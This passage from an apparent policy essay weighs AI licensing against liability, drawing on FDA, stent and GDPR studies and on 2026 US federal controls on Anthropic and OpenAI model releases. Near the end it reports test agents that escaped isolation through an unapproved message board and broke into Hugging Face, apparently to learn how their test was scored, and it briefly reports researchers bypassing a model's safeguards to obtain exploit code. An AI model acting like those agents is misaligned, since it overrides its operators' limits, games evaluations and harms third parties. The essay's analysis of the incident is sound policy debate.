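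Fiedler also doubted that the findings for Class III would apply widely, because the FDA had chosen devices that differed from the rest of the class. That doubt matters for larger claims based on this research. In a 2023 Cato Institute brief, Rogers suggested that similar changes to 2,500 more device types could be worth up to $55 billion a year if the same pattern held.

Frontier models resemble the reclassified devices even less. The FDA mostly relaxed its rules for established products, such as soft contact lenses, after years of experience with how they failed. Rogers found that safety improved more for older device types, and estimated that the risk of easing the rules disappeared after about 30 years for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. The reason behind these estimates, that makers cannot prevent failures they have not yet discovered, also applies to AI,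 although the numbers themselves do not. The research therefore supports relaxing a licensing regime as models become familiar more than it supports never having one.

Rogers's explanation also counts against Duffield's view that toolmakers should be spared both licensing and liability. If Rogers is right, devices became safer without FDA clearance because their manufacturers faced more liability instead.

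The economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town found a stronger case for testing riskier devices in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), which compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, the tubes that hold heart arteries open. Manufacturers could start selling stents in Europe after less testing. Testing raised costs and delayed products, but it also helped doctors learn which stents worked. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were close to the level that produced the greatest total benefit, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. The study covers one product, for which doctors already knew what to measure. Tests of frontier models are less developed. Smith described the science of AI evaluation in 2024 as in its infancy, and a weak test causes the same delay but provides less information.

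In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and co-authors tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. In their model, consumers lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. Since developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, the missing ones probably included some that people would have valued. This fits Duffield's argument that nobody knows what a tool is good for until the public has it. But the privacy law was not a licence, and it applied to many small developers whom a high threshold for AI would exempt. The study is therefore better evidence about broad regulation of AI than about a licence for a few frontier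 models.

### Why liability may come too late

The case for requiring approval before release depends on harms that a court cannot remedy afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate only models that might cause such harms. In 2023 they thought licensing existing models could be excessive, but they expected later models to have dangerous abilities that developers might miss in testing. They also doubted that developers could keep control of their models. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights online within a week, and a court could not have recovered the copies by awarding damages.

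Damages also lose their deterrent effect when the harm exceeds the company's wealth. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $50 billion. Removing the risk would be worth $1 billion to society on average, but only $50 million to the developer, which cannot lose more than it has. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would therefore benefit society, but the threat of a lawsuit would not give the developer enough reason to buy it. Rogers observed that small device makers could similarly escape large claims through bankruptcy, and suggested compulsory insurance for them. Insurance would help with moderate harms, but few insurers could pay for a catastrophe on this scale either.

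A victim also has to show what the developer did wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to assign liability properly. That is a good reason to require disclosure but does not by itself justify a licence.

Smith also thinks that the severity of the possible harms may favour licensing over liability. He describes how the government could separately license the data centre, the training of the model and its release. A licence at the earlier stages could require security against theft, because a check at release would come too late to prevent earlier thefts. But each extra licence adds fixed costs, and Smith warns that excessive rules could entrench a few powerful companies.

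Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, said at an event in September 2023 that developers would like to be more careful, but less scrupulous rivals would overtake any that slowed down alone (Brookings, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). He argued that shared standards, enforced by a referee, would let them all take more care. This argument gives companies a respectable reason to ask for regulation, so their support is not in itself a sign of capture.

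Adam Thierer of R Street answered that foreign developers would not obey the regulator. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model larger than Meta's, and China had 227 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, compared with 118 in the United States. Hendrycks replied that the supercomputer figures mostly reflected ordinary processors. He said that American companies dominated in the graphics chips that matter for AI and that the United States had substantial influence over their supply.

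Hendrycks made the stronger argument about chips, but Washington can restrict chip exports without licensing American developers. Thierer's objection is strong if the aim is to slow AI development everywhere, but weaker if the aim is to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model or letting someone steal it, since American law can reach that company whatever China does.

Thierer also said that the United States already had 434 federal agencies, many of which regulated AI in cars, medical devices and other uses. He wanted them to judge results and leave the design of AI systems alone. That works well where an agency is responsible for the use in question, but less well for a general model that could help someone make a pathogen. Anderljung and Korinek noted in 2024 that if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release such a model without safeguards, it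 was unclear what the government could do to stop the release.

### Standards and registration without a licence

Gillian Hadfield, who helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, said at the same event that it was too early for licensing. She proposed that developers of the largest models first register them and disclose their size, training data and test results. Nobody could sell or use an unregistered model, and the government could withdraw a model's registration if its developer supplied it to forbidden users. Her plan would avoid the wait for approval, but the power to withdraw registration would give officials some of the leverage they would have under licensing.

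Tom Wheeler wrote the Brookings article calling for standards and a regulator without licences. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. The government originally licensed broadcasters partly in the expectation that this would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler says that the industry then persuaded the government to weaken or abolish those expectations, and that the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

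Wheeler prefers standards that apply to every AI provider and deal with effects instead of design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The manufacturer had to meet the FCC's criteria for the signal but could otherwise design the toy as it liked.

Wheeler's experience is good evidence that companies can weaken the conditions of a licence, but the comparison with spectrum exaggerates the danger of monopoly. The FCC has to exclude some applicants because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests. Wheeler's alternative also has drawbacks. Companies can lobby to weaken a standard just as they can a licence condition, and standards for everyone would impose compliance costs that small developers would avoid under a licensing scheme with a high threshold. For the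 most dangerous models, the two approaches could be almost the same, because a standard that a model must meet before release works much like a licence.

Wheeler's best argument against licensing is about enforcement. The FCC uses vehicles to trace pirate radio signals, and it once found a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to spread in the same way through open models that people can modify at home. But a model on a private computer gives off no signal to trace, so his own standards would be just as hard to enforce there as licensing.

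## Federal control of model releases and AI incidents in 2026

Congress had not created an AI licensing agency by the spring of 2026, but the federal government began to decide who could use the newest models. Officials did this through requests, a voluntary testing programme and export-control law. Their actions are the closest test so far of Duffield's warnings about gatekeepers, although they involved only a few models and much about them remains secret.

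### The May vetting plan and the June order

Officials became worried after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to add more organisations, the White House refused and the company complied, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. The blogger doubted that the White House had any legal basis for refusing.

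In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a review of new AI models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models in advance (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, and a poor result had so far carried no penalty. President Trump postponed a ceremony to sign an order on prerelease review because he feared that the policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). An early draft included a request for access to models up to 90 days before release, which was shortened to 30 days in the final version.

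Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and the government helps to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

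That disclaimer limited only what officials could do under that one section, and another clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

### The export order against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

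Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer that evening.

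Anthropic later gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested on the same exploit task succeeded, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. Lutnick's letter offered no evidence, while Anthropic, though an interested party, described a comparison that an outsider with access to the models could check.

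The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Both grounds are doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

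The order also depended on treating a conversation with a chatbot as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if someone releases the technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. But the export rules make an exception for object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

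The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations on an approved list, which included more than 100 American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day after 19 days offline.

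Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help official testers, and substantial computing power. It said some of this extended earlier cooperation.

### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework

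In late June, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time and that about 20 partners would take part, according to Quartz (2026). The administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile users got the model, but its criteria for choosing customers were unclear, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) noted.

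O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". After CAISI had tested GPT-5.6, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The model was released to the public on 9 July.

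The official was right that the June order authorised no such permission. But OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival's best product off the market, so treating the request as optional would have been reckless.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classified the hacking test and the threshold for covered models. Secrecy is easy to justify there, since a published test might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. The order did not classify the framework's procedures, but an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". A coalition from left and right called for publication in September.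 Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. A start-up cannot plan its model or release schedule around procedures it has not seen. Critics of licensing predicted this entry barrier, which arose here without a licensing statute.

### How Duffield's predictions fared

Duffield appears to have published nothing about these events, but they bear on three of his earlier worries. They most strongly support his distrust of official discretion, because Lutnick could close a market by letter, without giving reasons, and reopen it for organisations of his choice. OpenAI's case is close to jawboning as Duffield defined it, since officials obtained a restriction that they said they had no power to require. However, the reported disputes were about hacking and do not show officials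 using a release decision to change what a chatbot says about politics, the abuse that most concerned him in his work on social media.

Duffield's prediction that controls would leave AI to vetted users also came true briefly, when GPT-5.6 was limited to approved partners for about two weeks. Not all the restrictions came from the government, since Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few partners before the government intervened. Restricting access also had a better justification than Duffield allowed. If a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, giving it to hospitals and banks first may protect the people who depend on those institutions. That justifies a short head start for defenders, but it would not have justified withholding Fable if Anthropic is right that weaker, publicly available models could do the same things.

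Duffield's expectation that restriction would favour military purposes is harder to judge. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its director decides which models the framework covers. But the order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves. Duffield also expected restricted research to move into government, but so far it has not, and commercial firms still build the models.

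The Pentagon's leverage is clearer in its dispute with Anthropic. It wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful use" of their products by the military. Other companies agreed. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Jessica Tillipman, quoted by thezvi, argued that the government could get much of the effect of compulsory model review by making cooperation a condition of federal contracts. Anthropic's refusal shows that a rich developer can resist that pressure for a while. In late June, though, the return of Fable reportedly depended on approval from the NSA and the Pentagon, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Anthropic therefore needed the consent of a department it was suing. It is unknown whether the lawsuit affected the decision, but any developer in that position would have reason to settle.

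These cases involve two companies and one administration over a few months, and the public knows about Lutnick's first letter because Bloomberg obtained it. They show that officials can control releases in this way, but provide little evidence of how often officials would do so under a statute with published rules.

### The Hugging Face break-in and user responsibility

The June order also applies a version of Duffield's rule that the person who misuses a tool should answer for the harm. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A month later, a break-in occurred with no such person to prosecute.

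In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

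No outside user ordered the attack, so under the rule in its simplest form nobody is responsible. A defender of Duffield could answer that OpenAI was also the user, because it was running the agents, and should be liable as one. This is sensible, but it changes the rule, because Duffield had in mind people who choose to do wrong, whereas OpenAI set a test and failed to contain it. Holding the company responsible requires a standard of care, so that a court can assess what precautions a competent operator would have taken.

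The rule would be harder to defend if a customer had been running the agents. Suppose a small business gave an agent an ordinary task and the agent broke into another company's computers to finish it. The owner would be the user, but would not have wanted the attack or known how to prevent it. The developer would know far more about how its agents behaved under pressure. If the law spared the developer because it only made the tool, the party best able to prevent the next attack would have the least reason to do so.

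The incident also poses a problem for supporters of licensing, because it happened during internal testing, and a licence that applied only to release would have come too late. The voluntary framework has the same gap, since it covers access before release but not how a company contains its own experiments. A licence for training or for the data centre, of the sort Smith describes, could require secure testing. It would also involve officials in development much earlier and give them leverage over the company.

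California has turned to liability, suing OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state is suing the developer over its own conduct, so the case doesn't require a guilty user. Courts are equipped to handle an attack on one company, and METR's investigation has already established much of what happened. But the suit came about four months after the attack, which would be far too late if the harm were an epidemic.

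### Who should be able to block a model

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk drew a different lesson from the summer than Duffield might have. thezvi argued in May that a review limited to the largest models, with formal, hard-to-abuse procedures, was necessary or soon would be. Opponents had made even preliminary rules politically toxic, and a government that had prepared nothing was now improvising. Anthropic took a similar position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), released the day it had to suspend access to Fable. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

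Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation quoted by thezvi, agreed that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal rules because they favour insiders. He still opposed prior review, as did the Abundance Institute.

The advocates are right that defeating a licensing bill does not guarantee that developers will be free to release models. thezvi predicted that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use a model, it would restrict training instead. But Lutnick already had a statute. It was a problem because it gave him broad powers, did not require him to give public reasons and let him act before any judge had looked at the evidence. Unless Congress said otherwise, a new licensing law would leave those powers in place, and a developer could satisfy the licensing agency and still receive a letter from Commerce.

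The bills under discussion in 2026 differ mainly in how far they go beyond collecting information. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nate Moran of Texas, deals with reporting and uses a capability threshold to determine which models it covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposes most technology regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic risks, called the draft very close to his own plan. Under Ball's plan, private auditors supervised by the government would check whether AI companies follow adequate safety practices. Elected officials would set the required level of safety, and technical bodies would work out how to measure it. Because the plan regulates companies instead of individual models, it could address failures of internal testing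 like OpenAI's without making every release wait for a decision.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, goes into the most detail about blocking models. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

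Making the government go to court, as *Freedman* required of film censors, would answer much of Duffield's objection to official discretion. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, Lutnick would have struggled to meet the draft's standard in June, because he would have had to explain how a task that Haiku 4.5 could do threatened a catastrophe. The standard's weak point is its requirement that the danger be "imminent". A model that helps someone make a pathogen may do its damage a year after release, through a person nobody has identified, so a judge could find the danger grave but not imminent. For open-weight models, that delay would be decisive, because by then the copies could not be recalled. A company that expects to defend such cases also has an interest in making them hard for the government to win.

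A court's involvement became more valuable in late June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The lawyer Ben Rossen, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that the leaders of a future AI commission with power to license training or restrict releases would have no protection from removal. Congress can still give such a commission clear criteria and deadlines, but it can no longer promise developers that the people applying them will be independent of the White House. Federal judges keep their posts whoever is president.
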